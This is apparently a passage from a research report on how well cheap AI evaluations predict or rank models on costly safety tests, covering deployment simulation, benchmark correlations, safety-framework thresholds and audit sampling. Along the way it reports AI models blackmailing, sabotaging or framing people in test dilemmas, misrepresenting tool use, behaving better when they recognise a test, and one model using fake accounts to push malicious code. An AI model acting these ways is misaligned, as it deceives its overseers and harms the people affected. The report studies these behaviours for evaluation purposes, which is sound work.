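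The first test was to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the categories that the challenging prompts also cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six errors were in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so the prompts predicted no change. When they did predict a direction, they were right in 7 of 10 cases. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

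Forecasting levels is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were around a factor of ten or more. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

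Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its advantage was in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 11 of these, and it was more accurate in 8 of them.

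To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't. Most of the largest errors came from this mismatch, not changes in what users asked. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think better engineering can remove much of the mismatch. Better engineering won't help with very rare behaviour, though, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

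Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So forecasts can be roughly right about how much models misbehave but poor at ranking them, especially when successive models differ by less than the typical forecasting error.

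In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give more detail on the public version, using five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat is mostly short conversations without tools.

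They also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an automated safety audit from Anthropic, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a Spearman coefficient of 0.973. By the invariance argument, this agreement provides no evidence of how often any of the 11 models misbehaves in real use.

### When an error changes the decision

If OpenAI had set a limit of 20 per 100,000 replies for each kind of misbehaviour, a forecasting error would matter only if the forecast and the actual rate were on opposite sides of the limit. If forecasts could be off by a factor of 1.5, only those between 13 and 30 would be in doubt. A factor of ten would widen that range to between 2 and 200, which includes 16 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4.

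The simulation would have led to the right decision in 16 categories and the wrong one in these four:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast per 100,000 | Actual per 100,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | Missed |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | Missed |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | Missed |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | False alarm |

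A large forecast error can also leave the decision unchanged. The forecast rate for fabricated facts was 127 and the actual rate was 322, but both are far above the limit. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given the right decision in 15 categories, only one fewer than the simulation.

One remedy is to investigate whenever a forecast exceeds an alert level set below the limit. With an alert level of 10 per 100,000, OpenAI would have caught nine of the ten categories that actually exceeded the limit, with five false alarms. Catching the tenth, calculator hacking, would have required an alert level of 1.7 or lower, which would have flagged at least 19 of the 20 categories. Such a margin protects against typical errors, but protecting against the largest ones requires investigating nearly every category.

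### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks define dangerous capabilities as levels, not ranks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Being more dangerous than the previous model is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching that threshold.

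OpenAI first runs automated tests, which the framework describes as proxies. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have reached the dangerous level. Costly "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, can check the automated results. An internal advisory group considers all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't decide the outcome. But if the scores stay below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. A proxy score that is far too low, as the simulation's was for calculator hacking, could therefore mean that nobody runs the costly test.

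Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar arrangement with an explicit margin. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so the margin has to cover progress between assessments as well as measurement error. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for the margin. The framework doesn't quantify the margin.

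Both companies also use something like anchors. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it distils or fine-tunes from one it has found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Google compares new versions of a model with the last version that had a full assessment, partly on general benchmarks. If the assessed model was below the threshold and the new one is no more capable, the new one should be below it too. This reasoning requires only a correct ranking, but it fails if the new model is more capable than the anchor.

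Anthropic has moved away from fixed test scores. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. The thresholds are still levels, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. In a note on an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

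OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with its Astra model. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Astra was then in much the same position as model D with a limit of 0.25, because the evidence was compatible with either side of the threshold. OpenAI therefore needed more measurements of Astra itself. Later that month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its safety framework. By September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as *Path to Astra* explains.

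## How well do cheap AI evaluations rank models on costly ones?

Most research on how well cheap tests predict costly ones is about capabilities, where many models have scores on both kinds of test. There is less evidence for safety tests, and much of it comes from groups of about 20 models.

### From short questions to agent scores

PACE, the method of Song and colleagues, predicts a model's score on a costly agent benchmark from about a hundred short questions. The researchers had 14 models that had taken both kinds of test. There were four targets: GAIA, which sets questions that require web browsing and other tools, and three software benchmarks. The short questions came from a pool of 44,238 in 19 existing benchmarks. For each target, PACE works like this:

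1. Calculate the rank correlation between each question's results and the target scores across the models, ignoring its sign.
2. Select 100 questions. Some have the highest rank correlations. The others must also contribute a lot to the main patterns in how the models differ across the whole pool.
3. Fit a regression to each of the two groups to convert a model's answers into a target score, and average the two predictions.

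The method therefore uses ranks to help choose the questions, but it uses the regressions to calibrate. To test the method, Song and colleagues removed each model in turn, repeated all the steps with the other 13, and predicted the removed model's score.

| Target | Average error (percentage points) | Spearman's coefficient | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
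| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

At the paper's prices, a hundred short questions cost about $1, while the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost about $600. Using the short questions saves money only on new models, because someone first has to run the panel of models on the target benchmark.

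Of the targets, SWE-bench Verified has the smallest prediction error but the worst predicted ranking, probably because the models' scores on it are so close that a prediction only two points off can put two models in the wrong order. SWT-bench has a larger error but a good predicted ranking.

Testing on held-out models is very important with so many questions and so few models. Lasso, a standard regression method that selects questions and fits weights in one step, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 points on held-out models. Its average Spearman coefficient was 0.99 on the models used to fit it and 0.46 on held-out models.

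PACE avoids most of this overfitting, but its results are still fragile. Song and colleagues fit the regressions to many versions of the target scores, each recalculated from a random resample of the target's tasks. Without this resampling, the correlation coefficient for SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.67 to 0.39. They give no error bars, but with 14 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the 0.67 figure.

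The questions that PACE chose for SWE-bench Verified are also odd. The benchmark's task is to fix bugs described in text, yet 63 of the 100 questions come from tests of visual puzzles and web-page images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply. Chance may also have affected the selection. Even if all 44,238 questions were unrelated to SWE-bench Verified, the best 100 would still have correlations with it of about 0.75 or more across 13 models. This is a reason not to read much into which questions were chosen, but it doesn't inflate the held-out results, because the held-out model plays no part in the selection.

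Eleven of the 14 models share a developer with another model in the panel, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do. When one is held out, PACE can still learn from the other. The test therefore shows how well PACE predicts the next version of a familiar model, and PACE may do worse on a model from a new developer.

### Filling in a table of scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) use scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their system, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

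It first converts each percentage score s to log odds, log(s/(100 − s)), and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then models each score as

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

Each model has two u's, and each benchmark has two v's. BenchPress estimates them from the known scores by solving for the u's with the v's fixed, then for the v's with the u's fixed, and repeating until the values settle. Other models' results have already determined the benchmark's values, so for a new model, BenchPress uses the few known scores to find the model's offset and u's. It then calculates the missing scores and converts them back to percentages.

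Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one factor, or three or more. The first is close to general capability. The second runs from coding and long-document tasks at one end to competition mathematics and web search at the other.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report several errors, all medians, so half of the individual errors are larger:

| Test | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Half of each model's scores hidden | 4.6 |
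| Five chosen benchmarks known | 3.9 |
| Newer models, one random score known | 9.2 |
| Newer models, five random scores known | 4.8 |
| Newer models, ten random scores known | 2.6 |

The error of 3.9 is the most favorable result, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks that gave the lowest error on this same table and counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. The tests on newer models are more realistic because, for each of 27 models, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier.

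These tests also count known scores as zero errors, which makes the median error in the last row much too low. Suppose a model has 25 published scores and ten are known. Ten of the 25 errors are then zero, so the median is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. With five known scores the distortion is mild, so 4.8 is probably the best estimate of BenchPress's median error on a new model.

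The predicted scores put 84% of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores differ by at least five points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried replacing every score with its rank among the models on that benchmark. This discarded the spacing between scores but barely increased the median error, which was 4.66 points compared with 4.63 for log odds. However, the method could only convert a predicted rank back into a score because other models had already taken the target benchmark, and their scores could be used to estimate the score at each rank.

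### How closely do benchmarks agree?

Epoch AI, a research group, compared the rankings from about 15 capability benchmarks and found a median Spearman coefficient of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI calls this a high degree of agreement.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 open models with at most 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall coefficient between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, and they describe the rankings as contradictory.

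The two results are closer than they look, because Kendall's coefficient is usually smaller than Spearman's on the same data. If scores follow a normal distribution, a Kendall coefficient of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.71. So in both studies, two benchmarks typically rank about three out of four pairs of models in the same order. That much agreement is enough to tell a leading model from a very weak one, but not to choose reliably between two similar models.

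Both figures also depend on which models are compared, since a wide range of release dates or sizes raises correlations. Some of Epoch AI's comparisons use as few as five shared models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some models having seen more data resembling a particular test, which makes them do better on it than their general ability would suggest. To remove this advantage, the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average Kendall coefficient rose to 0.76, equivalent to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.92, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

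A proxy can thus rank a model too high because the model's developer trained it on similar questions. Giving every model the same extra training before testing can correct this, but only for some safety evaluations. It could help estimate what a criminal might achieve by training an open model further. It wouldn't help check how a model behaves as released, because the extra training would change that behaviour. Outsiders also can't do it with models whose weights are secret.

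### Safety tests that disagree

In BenchPress's table, a benchmark labelled "Safety" is among the five with the weakest links to general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) had raised the opposite concern, arguing that apparent progress on safety benchmarks could reflect general capability instead. The paper did not rerun the same models as agents on several safety tests.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did so with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of their tests covered most of the models:

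- R-Judge asks a model to judge whether stored agent transcripts are unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the results its tools return.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps.

The three tests ranked the models quite differently. The Spearman coefficient was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm. (For R-Judge, these figures use specificity, the share of safe transcripts that a model correctly calls safe.)

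Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the model produced valid output on only 39% of the InjecAgent tasks. It may have looked safe on AgentHarm partly because it was bad at using tools.

Wang and colleagues then found that general knowledge, measured by MMLU and a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with safety in fictional scenarios, where a model could resort to blackmail or leak information, was −0.44, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. On the 20 models with both results, the gap between the two correlations was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48, so the contrast is fairly clear for these models. An evaluator who used general knowledge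 as a proxy for both outcomes would have got a useful ranking on customer service but a partly reversed ranking on safety.

The strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which wraps forbidden requests in text designed to get past a model's refusals. It was 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so we would expect them to agree. AgentHarm's correlation with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios was only 0.13.

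Even the 0.72 correlation is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues resampled the eight developers behind the 19 models, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have been 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

The scoring method can matter as much as the content of the test. On the same 18 models and after the same adjustment, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.41 with safety in the fictional scenarios, while recall, the share of unsafe transcripts that a model catches, had a correlation of −0.46. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

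### How little a small panel establishes

Wang and colleagues at first had only seven models with results on both R-Judge and AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, with models that are good at recognising safe behaviour being more willing to do harm. With 18 models it vanished. Other correlations in the study also changed as the panel grew:

| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
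|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 0.85 (9) | 0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and safety in fictional scenarios (adjusted) | 0.41 (18) | 0.23 (25) |
| General knowledge and safety in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| General knowledge and jailbreak safety | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

Four of the five moved towards zero. Striking results from small samples tend to be partly luck, so they often shrink when researchers follow them up. A change between panels may also be luck. For the fourth row, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so the data can't show whether newer models really differ from older ones.

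The original coefficient of −0.64 was weak evidence. If there were no true relationship, a sample of seven models would still give a coefficient at least that far from zero about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a coefficient of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

A rough 95% interval for a correlation r from n models comes from the formula

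tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)),

where artanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1, and tanh reverses this. For an observed correlation of 0.5 it gives:

| Models in panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

The correlation of 0.02 from 18 models has an interval of about −0.45 to 0.48. The larger panel therefore removes the evidence for a trade-off but is consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction. In Henderson's first simulation, a rank penalty helped when the correlation was above 0.5 and did harm when it was below 0.3. An evaluator would need about 70 models for an observed correlation of 0.5 to rule out a true correlation of 0.3. Real panels need to be larger than that because models from the same developer resemble each other.

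The uncertainty came from having few models, so running more test items on each one would not have helped much. When Wang and colleagues resampled the items in each of the three tests, they got almost the same ranking of models each time, with an average coefficient of at least 0.97.

### Making one test shorter

Some studies of cheap safety testing report much higher correlations, but they use a few items from a test to predict the full score on that same test, which is easier.

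Their main tool is item response theory, which exam boards developed for human tests. In the usual version, the probability that a model with ability θ responds safely to an item is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model responds safely half the time. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply the probability of a safe response, P, changes around that point. The information an item provides about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 0.5. For an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a response from a model with ability 1 provides about 14 times as much information as one from a model with ability 3, which would almost certainly respond safely.

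An adaptive test gives a model the most informative item for its current estimated ability, updates the estimate, and repeats.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated the item values from three quarters of the models and tested shortened benchmarks on the rest. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items produced rankings that closely matched those from the full benchmark (Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.94), at 1–3% of the cost.

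Careful item selection explains only part of this success. In ranking models by how strictly they refuse harmful requests, a fixed test of 25 selected items reached a coefficient of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for 25 random items. Selection helped more for truthfulness (0.83 against 0.67). With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well as the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator without the software could therefore use a random sample of items and lose little accuracy.

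Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) got similar results on six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Adaptive testing reached a coefficient above 0.90 wherever one was attainable, with a saving of at least 80%. They checked this on ten held-out models at a time and averaged the results over many random splits.

A short test can't predict a different target much better than the full test does. If a short test has a correlation of 0.94 with the full test, and the full test has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the short test's correlation with the target should be about 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47, assuming the short test's errors are unrelated to the target. Shortening the test saves nearly all of its cost and lowers the correlation by only 0.03, but the full test's correlation was only 0.5 to begin with. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise point out that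 a shortened benchmark predicts deployment no better than the original does.

Their data also include correlations between safety tests across 134 models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 (about 0.85 to 0.92 by the formula above), so either could be used to estimate how models rank on the other. But both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more of everything can score higher on the first two tests and lower on the third. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal. An evaluator who picks a proxy because it is described as a safety test could therefore get nearly any correlation with the target, including a negative one.

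Even one benchmark can mix several behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' results on HarmBench. About a quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, and the rest are harmful requests, made either directly or with a longer context. Treating these three kinds of item as measuring separate abilities predicted held-out responses better than any single ability did. Two models with the same total score can therefore differ in how they handle direct requests for help with weapons. If the target evaluation concerns weapons, the relevant items are probably a better proxy than the total, though a score based on fewer items is noisier.

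Stewart and colleagues also judged three other refusal tests too easy to separate current models, because models passed 92–94% of the items on average. Spagliardi and colleagues are more hopeful about one of them, Anthropic Red Team, because item response theory still spreads out models that score above 95%. On that test's 1,000 prompts, a model that scored 95.7% failed 43 and a model that scored 99.9% failed one, which is a real difference. But the order of two models that failed one prompt and three prompts depends on very little data.

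### Uplift trials and cyber ranges

Except for Deployment Simulation, whose target was real use, the safety comparisons above compare one artificial test with another. For dangerous capabilities, the most important comparison would be between cheap biology or cyber questions and a human uplift trial or a cyber range (a simulated network for a model to attack). Neither is a target in Song and colleagues' work or in the safety studies. Spagliardi and colleagues include WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology, but only to predict its full score from fewer questions.

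The uplift trial and the cyber range described earlier provide few results for individual models that can be compared with question scores. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial reported one pooled result for several models. AISI has published Zero Energy results for only three models. Two of them always broke in, and the third never did. A cheap cyber test would agree with that result if it ranked the third model last, which a random ranking would do one time in three.

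Measuring uplift for a panel of ten models in separate trials would cost about $19 million by METR's estimate. Even with ten models, if the cheap test had a correlation of 0.7 with measured uplift, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about 0.13 to 0.92. Noise within each trial would also make the observed correlation weaker than the true one. Cyber ranges are a more practical place to start, because they need no human participants. GPT-6.2 Astra and its two predecessors have already attempted Zero Energy, and evaluators could run older and weaker models on easier networks to get more than two distinct results.

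## Why might a ranking that held in the past stop holding?

Suppose an evaluator runs older models through a cheap cyber test and a series of simulated networks, and finds a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of results. The evaluator then wants to rank the next generation with the cheap test alone. The test may rank the new models much less reliably than it ranked the old ones, even if neither test changes and nobody games them, because the new models may be more alike.

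### Models that are closer together

When a panel runs from very weak models to very strong ones, it contains large differences that a proxy can rank correctly despite its errors. Among similar models, the differences are smaller but the errors are just as large, so the proxy is more likely to rank them incorrectly. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

Let r be the correlation in the old panel, and let u be the standard deviation of proxy scores among the new models divided by the old panel's. If a straight line relates proxy to target, with the same scatter around it everywhere, the correlation among the new models is

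r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If both scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the old panel, the proxy accounts for r² of the target's variance and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter. Among the new models, the proxy's part shrinks to r²u² while the scatter stays the same, so the squared correlation is r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²).

If the new models have 40% of the original spread, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.32/√(0.36 + 0.1024) = 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. If scores are roughly normal, the proxy would correctly order about 80% of pairs of old models but only 66% of pairs of new ones.

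Range restriction, where the models being compared span a narrower range of scores, makes the ranking less accurate. The relationship between proxy and target scores stays the same, so predictions of a new model's target score are as accurate and as well calibrated as before. PACE's results on SWE-bench Verified are probably an example.

An evaluator can use the formula to judge whether range restriction alone could explain a fall in correlation. If the formula predicts 0.47 and the new models' correlation is 0.2, something else may also have changed. But with 20 new models, the 95% interval around 0.2 runs from −0.27 to 0.59. That includes 0.47, so range restriction alone could explain the fall.

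A narrow range can also make a relationship look too strong if the analyst corrects for noise. In Schultzberg's example of a record that includes only interventions with above-average proxy results, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 1. The true effects have a variance of 1, and noise raises the total to 1.5. Selection cuts the observed variance of the proxy effects to about 0.55, so subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves only about 0.05. The covariance falls proportionally less, from 0.77 to 0.28, so the corrected R² would be about 2.4. Because R² cannot exceed 1, the procedure replaces this value with 1. An analyst can fix the problem by modelling the selection, but only if the developer's selection rule is known.

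### Training on the test

A proxy score can also become less informative when developers train models to improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

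| Training material | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They got the same improvement on the tests by training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises users who face a dilemma. The model trained on these conversations also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. So whether a better proxy score reflects less misbehaviour in general depends on how the developer achieved it.

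The same problem affects rankings of released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero without such training. The test puts them almost level, yet in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public post on the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. The test therefore can't rank the newer models.

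Training on the proxy test distorts a ranking most when only some developers do it. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus noise, with a correlation of 0.8, and half the developers train on the proxy test. If this raises their models' proxy scores by two standard deviations of the target without changing their target scores, the correlation falls to 0.62. If every developer's models gain the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.8, but predictions based on the old relationship are too favourable by about 1.3 standard deviations of the target.

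If some developers trained their models on the test, an evaluator can't correct the ranking by subtracting a standard amount from those models' scores, because the same training can affect models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on documents they saw earlier in training.

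### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its score may be misleading even if nobody trained it on the test. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 as part of their work on Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model. They used three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. One monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and another checked it for any reasoning about oversight.

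| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show whether the model thought about being tested while working. On AIME the detector was almost always right, but the model never mentioned an alignment test. The other two columns are closer to what matters for safety, though they don't capture any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

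More recent models may be more likely to suspect they are being evaluated. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Each of these figures describes a single model, so none of them shows that a ranking has changed. A ranking changes only if awareness affects some models more than others. If awareness halved every model's failure rate in tests, the measured rates would be too low, but the models would stay in the same order.

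Some evidence suggests that evaluation awareness differs between models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI lab, and found less unprompted awareness in a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has also used interpretability tools to look for audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of such transcripts was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

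As a rough calculation, suppose awareness prevented all misbehaviour in those transcripts, and the other transcripts show how the models act in real use. Mythos 5.2's true misbehaviour rate would then be 1.75 times its measured rate (1/0.57), and Opus 5's would be 1.47 times its measured rate. The ranking would wrongly show Mythos 5.2 as safer only if Opus 5's measured rate were higher than Mythos 5.2's by less than 19%. If awareness improved only Mythos 5.2's behaviour, the ranking could be wrong for gaps of up to 75%. The error could be larger still if models are most often aware in the scenarios where they would otherwise misbehave most.

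A newer model's better rank might not carry over to real use if the model behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

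Awareness of being tested could also make results look too bad, if a model acts recklessly because it thinks no real people are involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence because, as Apollo Research (2026) warns, an aware and deceptive system could look harmless in tests and act differently after release.

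### Approval rules that hide their own errors

Once evaluators trust a proxy, they can save money by skipping the costly test for models or changes with good proxy results. But if the proxy later stops working, the resulting errors will be among the cases that skipped the test, where nobody is collecting the target data that would reveal them.

Schultzberg's rule for releasing product changes has this problem because it sends only changes with middling proxy results to an A/B test. Schultzberg proves that the data from those tests are consistent with any failure rate among the approved changes, from 0% to 100%, so no analysis of the existing data can determine the actual rate.

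In one simulation of this problem, teams propose 150 changes per round, and from the seventh round onwards, proxy gains beyond two percentage points make the true outcome worse. The rule still releases about 19 changes a round, and 31% of them are useless or harmful, although it was designed to keep that share below 10%. A monitor that checks the changes still going to A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

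Schultzberg proposes also running the A/B test on a random share of the approved changes. With 40% of releases audited, a similar monitor detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 rounds, or roughly 27 audits. All changes then go back to A/B testing, which reduces harmful or useless releases after the break from 59 per run to 23. Using the audits to continually re-estimate the rule instead results in 31 such releases, because no rule based on the proxy alone can meet the 10% target after the break.

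The audits must be random. If evaluators audit only the cases that look suspicious, the results don't represent the rest. The number of audits depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to catch. If a share p of approved cases would fail the costly test, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate p is 5%, 59 audits give a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one failure. The number of audits needed for that chance is about 3/p, so a failure rate of 1% requires about 300. If the costly test detects only 80% of true failures, a 5% failure rate requires 74 audits instead of 59. A small pool of cases needs fewer audits. If five of 100 approved cases would fail, 45 audits are enough.

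Fifty-nine audits without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. A single failure among the 59 wouldn't show that the rate is above 5%, since the 95% interval would run from almost zero to about 9%.

A developer can afford 59 audits that use agent benchmarks, but not 59 human uplift trials. A developer that releases ten models a year would also need about six years to collect 59 results on whole models, even if it audited every one, and by then the early results would be weak evidence about its current models. Random audits are more practical for training changes, or for the episodes of a single model, where an automatic judge's scores determine which transcripts the experts can skip.

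### Checks before reusing a ranking

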